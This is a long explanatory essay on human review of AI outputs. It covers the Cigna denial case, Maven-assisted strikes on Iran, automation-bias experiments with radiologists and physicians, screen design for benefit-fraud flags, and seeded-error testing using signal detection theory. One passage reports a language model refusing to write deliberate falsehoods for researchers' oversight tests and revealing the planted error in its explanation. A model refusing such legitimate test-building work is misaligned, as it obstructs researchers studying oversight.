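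A judge at that stage has to assume that the patients' factual allegations are true, so the 1.2-second figure remains an allegation. Cigna calls it inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) and maintains that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, both sides asked the court to give the patients until 29 October 2026 to apply to represent a wider class. The trial was then scheduled for the end of November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

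### Maven and the strikes on Iran

When AI produces proposals faster, λ rises, but a person still needs the same amount of time to check each one. This is one of the worries about the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials acknowledged the US military's use of the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. One strike that day killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, at a school in Minab.

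The average review time per target can't be calculated, because nobody has published the number of reviewers. If a single team had reviewed 1,000 targets one at a time over 24 hours, each would have had about 86 seconds. With ten teams working in parallel around the clock, each target could have had about 14 minutes, and with a hundred teams more than two hours. Officials had been developing potential targets for years, so some of the review may have happened long before the war. But hundreds of new locations were added to the lists in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have "exceedingly small" windows in which to review targets, though this is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement.

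Pentagon officials insist that human commanders decide on strikes and that Maven does not select targets independently, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Retired general David Petraeus also believes that a human made the final decision on the Minab strike. But Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes's *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a commander can approve a recommendation without having time to check it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so it remains unclear how much anyone relied on the software and what the people who approved the strike examined.

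The intelligence was out of date, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The military has since changed Maven to flag inconsistencies in the intelligence, and has tightened the procedures for rechecking planned targets. If the sources are right, more warnings will help only if commanders give analysts time to follow them up, and postpone a strike when the analysts cannot do so.

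## What reviewers are shown, and in what order

Extra time helps a reviewer only if the screen shows something to check the output against. Suppose an official at the national benefits agency opens a flagged claim and sees only a name, "Fraud risk: 87" and two buttons, "confirm" and "dismiss". Spending longer on this screen would not help the official judge whether the score is right.

The official can only agree with a flag or guess. Of the agency's 2,400 daily flags, 120 are wrong. Officials who confirm every flag catch none of these, while those who dismiss a random tenth catch about 12 but also dismiss about 228 of the 2,280 correct flags. The second group's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 10%, so they are not telling wrong flags from correct ones. Officials might do a little better by dismissing only the flags with the lowest scores, but the software could apply that rule without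 them.

### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer is capable of identifying them, and whether the available interventions work. The screen largely determines whether an error is detectable. To disagree for a good reason, a reviewer needs:

- the underlying evidence, such as the payslip itself;
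- information the system did not have, such as a letter that arrived after it scored the claim;
- the system's known weak spots, such as a tendency to count a one-off bonus as regular pay;
- the system's uncertainty, in a form the reviewer can interpret, as Article 14(4)(c) requires. A score of 87 could mean that 87% of such flags are correct, or only that the claim looks riskier than 87% of others.

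Weak spots and uncertainty tell the official where to look. Only the evidence can settle whether this particular flag is wrong.

### How wrong suggestions mislead experts

A suggestion can also change how people look at the evidence. Some of the clearest measurements of this automation bias come from radiology, because the evidence is an image that is always on the radiologist's screen.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

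| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images that had a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the AI was simulated, so the figures may not hold for a real product. The radiologists also never worked without suggestions, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them.

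In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they assessed the same cases with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. The cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also fixated slightly less often on these images when they had the tool. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was wrong.

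False alarms did less harm. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. Low scores beside the marks may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, none scoring above 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the patient when working unaided, but only two did with AI. Checking marks also took time, and the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases without marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

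This study was small, and the unaided round always came first. Almost a quarter of the cases were cancers the tool had missed, because the researchers had deliberately added difficult ones.

Other studies give mixed results on how well experience protects people from AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels, and the AI sometimes marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such cases as unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

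Written advice from a language model can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

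About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course did not make the physicians immune, but it may have helped somewhat. The trial could not test this because it had no untrained group for comparison.

### When people and AI do better together

Researchers include many system errors in these experiments, but a good system is usually right. An organisation therefore also needs to know whether a person and a system do better together than either does alone.

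*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

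On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on which one was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the same design produced both outcomes:

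| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost performance when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), which is what most reviewers do. The combinations seemed to gain when people created something such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

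This does not justify dropping an agency's reviewers whenever the system is more accurate, because average performance does not show whether reviewers prevent the most harmful errors. A benefits official may also have a document the software lacked, whereas participants in the experiment above had only the review or picture and the AI's prediction, sometimes with a note on its accuracy.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each step, so the agents may have made errors nobody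 noticed.

The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. At the benefits agency, software could find the payroll records that contradict a claim, and an official could judge whether a payment was wages or a one-off bonus. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these comparisons are exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

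The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its output. They may not have caught more errors, though, because a persuasive explanation can raise accuracy just by making people agree more often with an AI that is usually right.

### Recording a judgment first

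Reviewers who commit to an answer before they see the system's output have to examine the evidence themselves, and they can then compare their conclusion with the output.

Order affects how much influence AI has. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews influenced people most when shown before the reviews. People who had read the reviews first often did not change their opinion at all. Negative summaries also had more influence than positive ones, which is a reason for caution with a fraud flag.

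In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three steps. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer after each. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. But the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could have done much better by following it. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to change it.

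Judgment-first review therefore risks making reviewers stubborn, and it also takes longer. It makes most sense where reviewers are good at the task or have information the system lacks. The evidence that it helps reviewers catch errors is still indirect, because *First Impressions* measured opinions and Cohen and colleagues had everyone in the puzzle study answer first.

Asking reviewers how confident they are seems to add little. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that this did not substantially improve people's ability to follow the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong.

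### Why explanations can increase acceptance of wrong outputs

Explanations are meant to expose faulty reasoning so that reviewers can reject the output. But a language model usually gives reasons for its answer whether or not the answer is right, and those reasons may not reflect how it got there. Reviewers may also take fluent writing as a sign of expertise, or notice that an explanation is present without examining it closely.

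In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult questions along with prepared AI responses. Explanations made participants more likely to rely on both correct and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers but reduced it on wrong ones. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

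In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied what happens when people cannot check an answer themselves. They asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to very hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What participants saw | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
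| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and the model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helped people accept more correct answers and also reject more wrong ones. Each condition had 25 people who each judged four wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points is about seven judgments and could be chance. Participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful more often (83%) than the two-sided one (72%). An agency that let its officials choose the explanation they liked best might therefore get the more misleading one.

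In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or how much a person earned. Participants followed the AI more often when it explained its prediction in neutral language than when it gave only the prediction, but their accuracy did not change significantly. Much of the extra agreement seems to have been with wrong predictions.

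Explanations can still help in some tasks. Cohen and colleagues also tested 80 people on logic questions from the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5% and corrected 27.5% of its errors. With explanations from a language model, people scored 72.5% and corrected 47.5% of the errors, still less than half. In a similar test with visual puzzles, people given such explanations corrected only 16.2% of the errors. This may be because readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify.

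An explanation of a fraud flag should therefore point to something the official can check. "The May payroll record shows £2,450" is useful, while "the claimant's profile indicates elevated risk" is not. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people open linked sources, so the record should also be on the same screen. In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that the evidence mattered most to participants, with or without an explanation, and that showing it beside the output made them engage with sources much more. Displaying evidence this way takes up space and reading time, so the agency has to choose the documents that are relevant to the decision.

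### Confidence displays

Telling reviewers how confident the system is could help them concentrate on doubtful cases, but the results are mixed. *Engaging with AI* found that this information helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probabilities for each option corrected 37.5% of its errors, the highest share of any group, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, people who saw the probabilities scored 47.0%, slightly lower than people who saw only the answer.

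More detail does not necessarily make a display better. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o on logic questions and on estimating the number of beans in a jar. One version highlighted words the model was uncertain about. Of the three interventions tested, this had the least effect on reliance, and it worsened participants' impressions of the advice. Readers may not realise that such highlighting reflects uncertainty about individual words, not about whether the answer is right.

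A second opinion from other models looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and traffic light based on the average of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which part of the display helped.

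With any confidence display, reviewers may relax when confidence is high, which makes confident errors harder to catch. If a model makes an error because it read a faulty file, three other models that read the same file could also agree with it.

### Warnings and deliberate delays

A general warning is easy to add and may help with the awareness of automation bias that Article 14(4)(b) mentions. But it doesn't identify which output is wrong, so people may just become more sceptical of everything. Bo and colleagues found that their measures tended to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. A standing reminder to verify the answer improved people's choices on the logic questions but not on the bean estimates. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, warning professionals that the AI might lead to discrimination made no difference to how often they followed the AI.

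Deliberate delays belong to a group of measures called cognitive forcing, which interrupt quick judgments so that people think the case through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these measures to medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists, a "diagnostic time-out" and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But the experiment also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they liked it, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

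Bo and colleagues tested a related idea in which the model gave guidance but left the reader to work out the answer. Participants became better at sticking with their own answers when these were right, but they took significantly longer. At the benefits agency, an extra 30 seconds on each of 2,400 daily flags would take 20 hours of staff time a day. A countdown alone also gives officials nothing new to examine, and they may spend it looking at their phones. If the agency adds a delay, it should include a task, such as finding one document that could contradict the flag.

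### A screen for a benefit-fraud flag

The agency could combine the more promising measures in a four-stage screen, where the official has to complete each stage before the next appears.

| Stage | What the official sees | What the official can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence | The claim, payslips, payroll record and letters, with a mark on anything that arrived after the software ran. No score or suggested decision. | Open and compare documents, or ask the family for a missing one |
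| 2. First judgment | "How much of the family's May income counts?" and the choices "keep paying", "stop" and "unsure" | Enter an amount and a provisional decision, which the software saves |
| 3. System's output | The suggested decision, the amount behind it, the records the software used and lacked, its known weak spots, and how often flags of this type have been correct in tests | Open the records on which the two amounts differ |
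| 4. Final decision | "Keep paying", "stop", "keep paying and wait for a document" and "ask a colleague", in buttons of equal size with none selected | Decide, give a one-line reason, report a fault, or pause this type of proposal |

Suppose the income limit is £2,000 a month and the payroll record for May shows £2,450. On the screen with only a score, the official would have no reason to dismiss the flag. Here, the payslip shows £1,750 in wages and a £700 holiday bonus. If the rules spread a one-off bonus over twelve months, only £58 of it counts in May, so the official enters £1,808 and chooses "keep paying".

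In the third stage, the official sees that the software counted the full £2,450 and that it sometimes treats bonuses as monthly pay. The official now knows why the two amounts differ, keeps the first decision and reports the fault.

In another case, the official may enter £1,750 and then see at the third stage that the software found wages from a second employer. The official can open that record, check that it belongs to the same person and change the decision. DWP never shows reviewers the score. This protects their independence more strongly, but a reviewer who has overlooked a record gets no prompt to look again.

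Whatever the layout, officials know that claims reach them when the software flags them, so the agency could mix in some randomly chosen claims, as DWP does. The extra stages would also lengthen each review, so the agency would need more reviewers. However, it would have a record of what officials thought before and after they saw the output. On claims with known answers, it could use this record to check whether the software corrected officials' mistakes or led them to change correct decisions.

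## Testing whether reviewers catch errors, and what a failed test requires

The four-stage screen records what officials decide, but the agency still has to find out whether those decisions are right. The easiest figure to calculate from these records is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject. ICO's *Human review*, an audit toolkit, calls for organisations to log each override and the reason for it. The log is worth keeping, but the override rate alone is weak evidence of whether reviewers decide correctly.

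Offices can report the same override rate even when their reviewers catch very different shares of the system's errors. Suppose three offices each handle 1,000 outputs and override 20, a rate of 2%. In the first, the system made 20 errors and reviewers caught them all. In the second, it made 100 errors and reviewers caught 20. In the third, it also made 100 errors, but reviewers caught none and rejected 20 correct outputs instead.

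A high override rate is no better evidence than a low one that reviewers catch errors. Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An office could satisfy such a rule by rejecting outputs at random. Green also cites several experiments in which people's overrides tended to make decisions worse.

Asking reviewers how confident they are doesn't reliably show whether they caught the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed these defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

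To measure what reviewers catch, an organisation needs cases where it already knows the answer. It can create them by placing known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among real cases.

### A test with 50 seeded errors

Suppose the benefits agency gives its officials 1,000 outputs to review. It has planted errors in 50 of them, and two experienced colleagues have independently confirmed that the other 950 are correct. Without that confirmation, the agency could mistake the discovery of a real error for a false alarm.

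| | Officials reject | Officials accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct outputs | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The hit rate is 40/50 = 0.80, and the false-alarm rate is 95/950 = 0.10. The agency needs both figures, because an official who rejected everything would have a perfect hit rate. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. They recommend placing true but surprising statements next to the errors.

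Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of being wrong, and that this impression varies from case to case along a bell curve. Wrong outputs have their own curve, further along the scale than the curve for correct ones. The reviewer rejects any output whose impression exceeds a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

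d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Officials who dismiss a random tenth of all flags have hit and false-alarm rates of 0.10, so their d′ is zero.

If a manager just urges the officials to be more suspicious, the officials will move their cut-off without getting better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. With a d′ of 2.1, they can raise their hit rate to 0.90 only by letting their false-alarm rate rise to 0.20. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs, they need something like better evidence, more skill or more time.

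Small tests need an adjustment, because z is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1. Peh and colleagues add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so an official who catches five out of five errors gets a hit rate of 5.5/6, or 0.92.

The 0.80 is also only an estimate, since officials might have done better or worse on 50 other errors. A common method, the Wilson interval, includes every true hit rate h that is reasonably compatible with the result:

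|0.80 − h| ≤ 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/50)

Solving this gives a 95% interval from about 0.67 to 0.89. With 200 seeded errors and the same hit rate, the interval would narrow to between 0.74 and 0.85. For one official who caught eight out of ten, it would run from 0.49 to 0.94, which is far too wide to judge that person's work.

### When few outputs are wrong

In the test, 5% of the outputs were wrong. Suppose the provider then improves the software so that only 1% of real outputs are wrong, and the officials still catch 80% of wrong outputs and reject 10% of correct ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, and the officials catch 80 of them. They also reject 990 of the 9,900 correct outputs. Only 80 of their 1,070 rejections, or about 7%, are justified.

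Whether the review is still worthwhile depends on how much harm the two kinds of mistake do. The net benefit per case is

pHL − (1 − p)FM − c

where

- p is the error rate, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong;
- H is the hit rate;
- F is the false-alarm rate;
- L is the harm from an error that nobody corrects;
- M is the harm from rejecting a correct output;
- c is the cost of reviewing one case.

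The first term is the harm that reviewers prevent, and the second is the harm they cause. With an error rate of 1% and no review cost, the net benefit is 0.008L − 0.099M, which is positive only if L is more than 0.099/0.008, or about 12.4, times M. With an error rate of 5%, L only needs to be more than about 2.4 times M.

At the benefits agency, an uncorrected error means an eligible family loses its payment, while a wrongful rejection means an ineligible family gets paid for longer. Losing the rent money could easily be more than 12 times as harmful as the overpayment. If the agency values these harms at £1,000 and £50, the review produces a benefit of £3.05 per case before costs. But if eight minutes of an official's time costs £4, the review makes a net loss of 95p per case.

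When errors are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching every error. If the officials halved their false-alarm rate, the ratio they need would fall from 12.4 to 6.2. If they caught every error but still rejected a tenth of the correct outputs, it would fall only to 9.9.

Officials should therefore become more reluctant to reject outputs as the system improves. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best cut-off. In a simplified form, a reviewer should reject an output if the evidence is at least

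(1 − p)/p × M/L

times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is correct. If L is 20 times M, this figure is about 1 at an error rate of 5% and about 5 at 1%. In the standard model, officials with the same sensitivity who adjusted their cut-off would catch only 62% of the errors, but their false-alarm rate would fall to 3.5%. The agency would then gain about 50p per case after the cost of the review. Officials can make this adjustment only if someone tells them that the error rate has changed.

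The net-benefit formula rests on several assumptions:

- officials perform as well in ordinary work as in the test;
- every output would take effect if nobody reviewed it;
- officials who reject a wrong output replace it with the right decision;
- the errors they miss are no more serious than those they catch;
- someone can put both harms on one scale, which takes a value judgment.

The formula also leaves out benefits beyond the individual case, such as a provider fixing a fault that an official reported. A negative result is therefore a reason to examine the review step closely, but is not enough on its own to justify abolishing it.

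### Airport screeners and threats that exist only on the screen

Many airports test their baggage screeners with something very like seeded errors, although the screeners aren't checking an AI system. Real bombs and guns almost never appear in the X-ray images they examine, so software inserts pictures of threats into the images of some real bags, and missing one harms nobody. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that inserting these pictures makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback and measures their hit rate. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass an image test before they return to screening.

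In its original version, the European Commission's *EC Regulation 2015/1998* (2015) requires X-ray operators to renew their certification at least every three years, through a standard image test and an evaluation of their performance at work. Operators who do not pass within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, lose their authorisation. Airports that use projected threats as on-the-job training need a library of at least 6,000 images showing at least 1,500 different threat articles. The AI Act sets no such requirements for recruiters or benefits officials.

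At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, officers detected 88% of the projected threats, but some of the images were easy to recognise as fakes. The researchers had 51 officers rate 600 images, and 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene. For example, a threat might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags. An officer who learns to spot the software's mistakes could score well without getting better at finding real threats. The 88% also does not measure how many harmless bags the officers stopped.

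### Seeding errors without harming anyone

An airport can test an officer with an image of a gun that isn't there, but a deliberately wrong benefit decision or insulin dose in a live system could take effect. The "forced error" mode that AESIA recommends therefore runs only in a test environment. Deployers would use it before launch and for training. In the agency's example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. This also tests whether the reviewer's own decision is right, which is only an assumption in the net-benefit formula.

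The drawback is that people in a test environment know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* notes the same problem in forensic laboratories, where analysts may behave differently in a declared test than in casework. In a 1977 national study, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on samples disguised as routine work than on samples they knew to be tests.

Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center hides test cases in its normal workload. Its quality staff, who are separate from the analysts, prepare evidence with invented names and the police department's usual packaging. From 2015 to 2018 they submitted 973 such cases, and analysts identified only 51 as tests.

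The laboratory also keeps the tests from affecting its real work. For fingerprint tests, staff volunteers registered their prints under false names in the local database. These tests involve only property and other nonviolent crimes, because analysts search prints from those crimes only in the local database, not the state or federal ones. Analysts also compare DNA profiles with an internal list of staff and purchased samples, which keeps test profiles out of the national database.

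The benefits agency could start with AESIA's test mode before launch and later add a few hidden cases to the live queue, with similar precautions:

- The claimants are invented, so no real family is waiting for the decision.
- The software blocks all payments and letters for seeded cases.
- A small team outside the officials' line of management keeps the list and checks every day that no seeded case has slipped through.
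- The agency excludes these cases from its fraud statistics and from the data it uses to train the model.
- Officials know that the agency runs such tests, but not which cases are seeded.
- The staffing plan includes the time these cases take, so that real families do not wait longer.

If an error could take effect before anyone could block it, as with an insulin pump, the organisation should stay with the test environment.

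The errors also need to resemble real ones. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* argues that a proficiency test must include tasks of varying difficulty to separate the best performers from the worst. For tests on AI-written drafts, Peh and colleagues plant the kinds of error that other studies have found to be common, such as unsupported additions. They insert the errors with ordinary code after the model has replied. When they instead instructed the model to state a falsehood, it refused, and its explanation sometimes revealed that an error was meant to be planted.

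The rate of seeded errors also affects the result. If 5% of test cases are wrong but only 1% of real ones are, officials may be more alert during the test than on a normal day. To include 50 errors at the real rate of 1%, the agency would need 5,000 cases. That is about two days of flags for the whole agency, but roughly 160 working days for a single official. The agency can therefore test its team at the real error rate, but would have to seed errors at a higher rate to test one person.

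Seeded errors cover only mistakes that somebody thought of. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a useful supplement, in which companies that use AI in research record defects discovered later, how serious they were, how long they took to find, and whether a person had reviewed the output. The benefits agency could do the same with successful appeals, although many families never appeal.

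Unfair outputs are harder to seed in a test than inaccurate ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to both. But the agency can't count a missed unfair decision as an error until someone defines what would have been fair, and some unfairness shows only across many cases.

### Checklists and experiments

An organisation may also have to convince a regulator that it complies with Article 14. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum compare two ways of checking this.

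| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor does | Confirms, for example, that reviewers have had training, know about overreliance and have a stop button | Has reviewers monitor the system for a set time, and measures whether they detect errors and override them correctly |
| Strengths | Quick, and similar to existing audits | Provides evidence that oversight works, and can compare different designs |
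| Costs | Little staff time, but the organisation may pass with oversight that does not work | Time, money and people with experience of running such studies |
| Open problems | No list can cover every skill and working condition that matters | Results may not carry over to other settings, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test |

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by adding a test when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. That condition seems too weak, because an office whose staff have all taken the course and have a working stop button would clearly pass the checklist even if the staff miss most errors. It would be better to use the checklist to reject arrangements that obviously cannot work, such as those where the reviewer has no override button, and then to test those that pass.

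They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards as the best possible. Until the draft European standard on human oversight or another text sets minimum figures, an organisation can at least write down its own before the test. In its toolkit, the ICO asks for a plan like this, stating the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and expects the organisation to report the results to senior management. It also lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that human review is meaningful.

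Small organisations may struggle with all this, but a large one needs only a modest amount of staff time. At eight minutes per case, officials need about 133 hours to review the 1,000 test outputs, and their two colleagues need about 253 hours to confirm the 950 correct ones. Together, that is not much more than the 320 hours the agency spends on reviews every day, although someone also has to write the seeded errors. A council with three recruiters could start with the provider's test results and run a smaller test of its own.

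### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Besides objecting to the lack of testing, Green argued in 2022 that people cannot perform the oversight that policies on government algorithms expect of them, and that these policies nonetheless make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about its system by pointing to the official who checks the output. When the system causes harm, the official takes the blame, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

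One of Green's examples is the 2016 case *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk, when sentencing. It was worried about errors and bias, so it required a written list of concerns to accompany the tool and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

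Green also discusses a Black man whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the system's users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better investigators might have prevented this arrest, but Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

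Green concludes that if officials cannot trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. If the algorithm ignores a factor that matters for the decision, the agency should add that factor or stop using the algorithm.

To enforce this, Green would require an agency to complete the written justification before adopting an algorithm, at least for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first have to show in it that the use does not cross a "red line", such as a ban on facial recognition by the police. It would then assess how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could largely take over decisions that need little discretion, while people alone should make decisions that need a lot of discretion if the algorithm is untrustworthy. In cases between these two, the agency would need evidence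 that the algorithm improves human decisions.

Researchers would produce the evidence for human oversight in two stages. They would first run quick laboratory experiments with members of the public to find problems and try out remedies, and then test the people who do the job. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggested that decisions would improve and that reviewers could do what the plan required. It would also need a plan for monitoring them afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the justification. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

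### How far the argument goes

Sterz and colleagues offer a possible reply to Green, since their four conditions imply that oversight can work if it is designed properly. On this view, many of the failures Green describes come from poor design rather than the limits of human ability. Baggage screening lends some support, as trained officers who get regular feedback find most of the projected threats. But officers can see a gun in the image, while the evidence that a benefit decision is wrong may be in another department's database.

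Green accepts that better design could help and says how much is an open empirical question. But agencies often adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask people to check the predictions. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, adding a person to a more accurate AI made the results worse on average. This is a strong reason to doubt a reviewer who has only the same data as the system, but a weaker one when the reviewer can telephone the family or open a payslip that the software never received.

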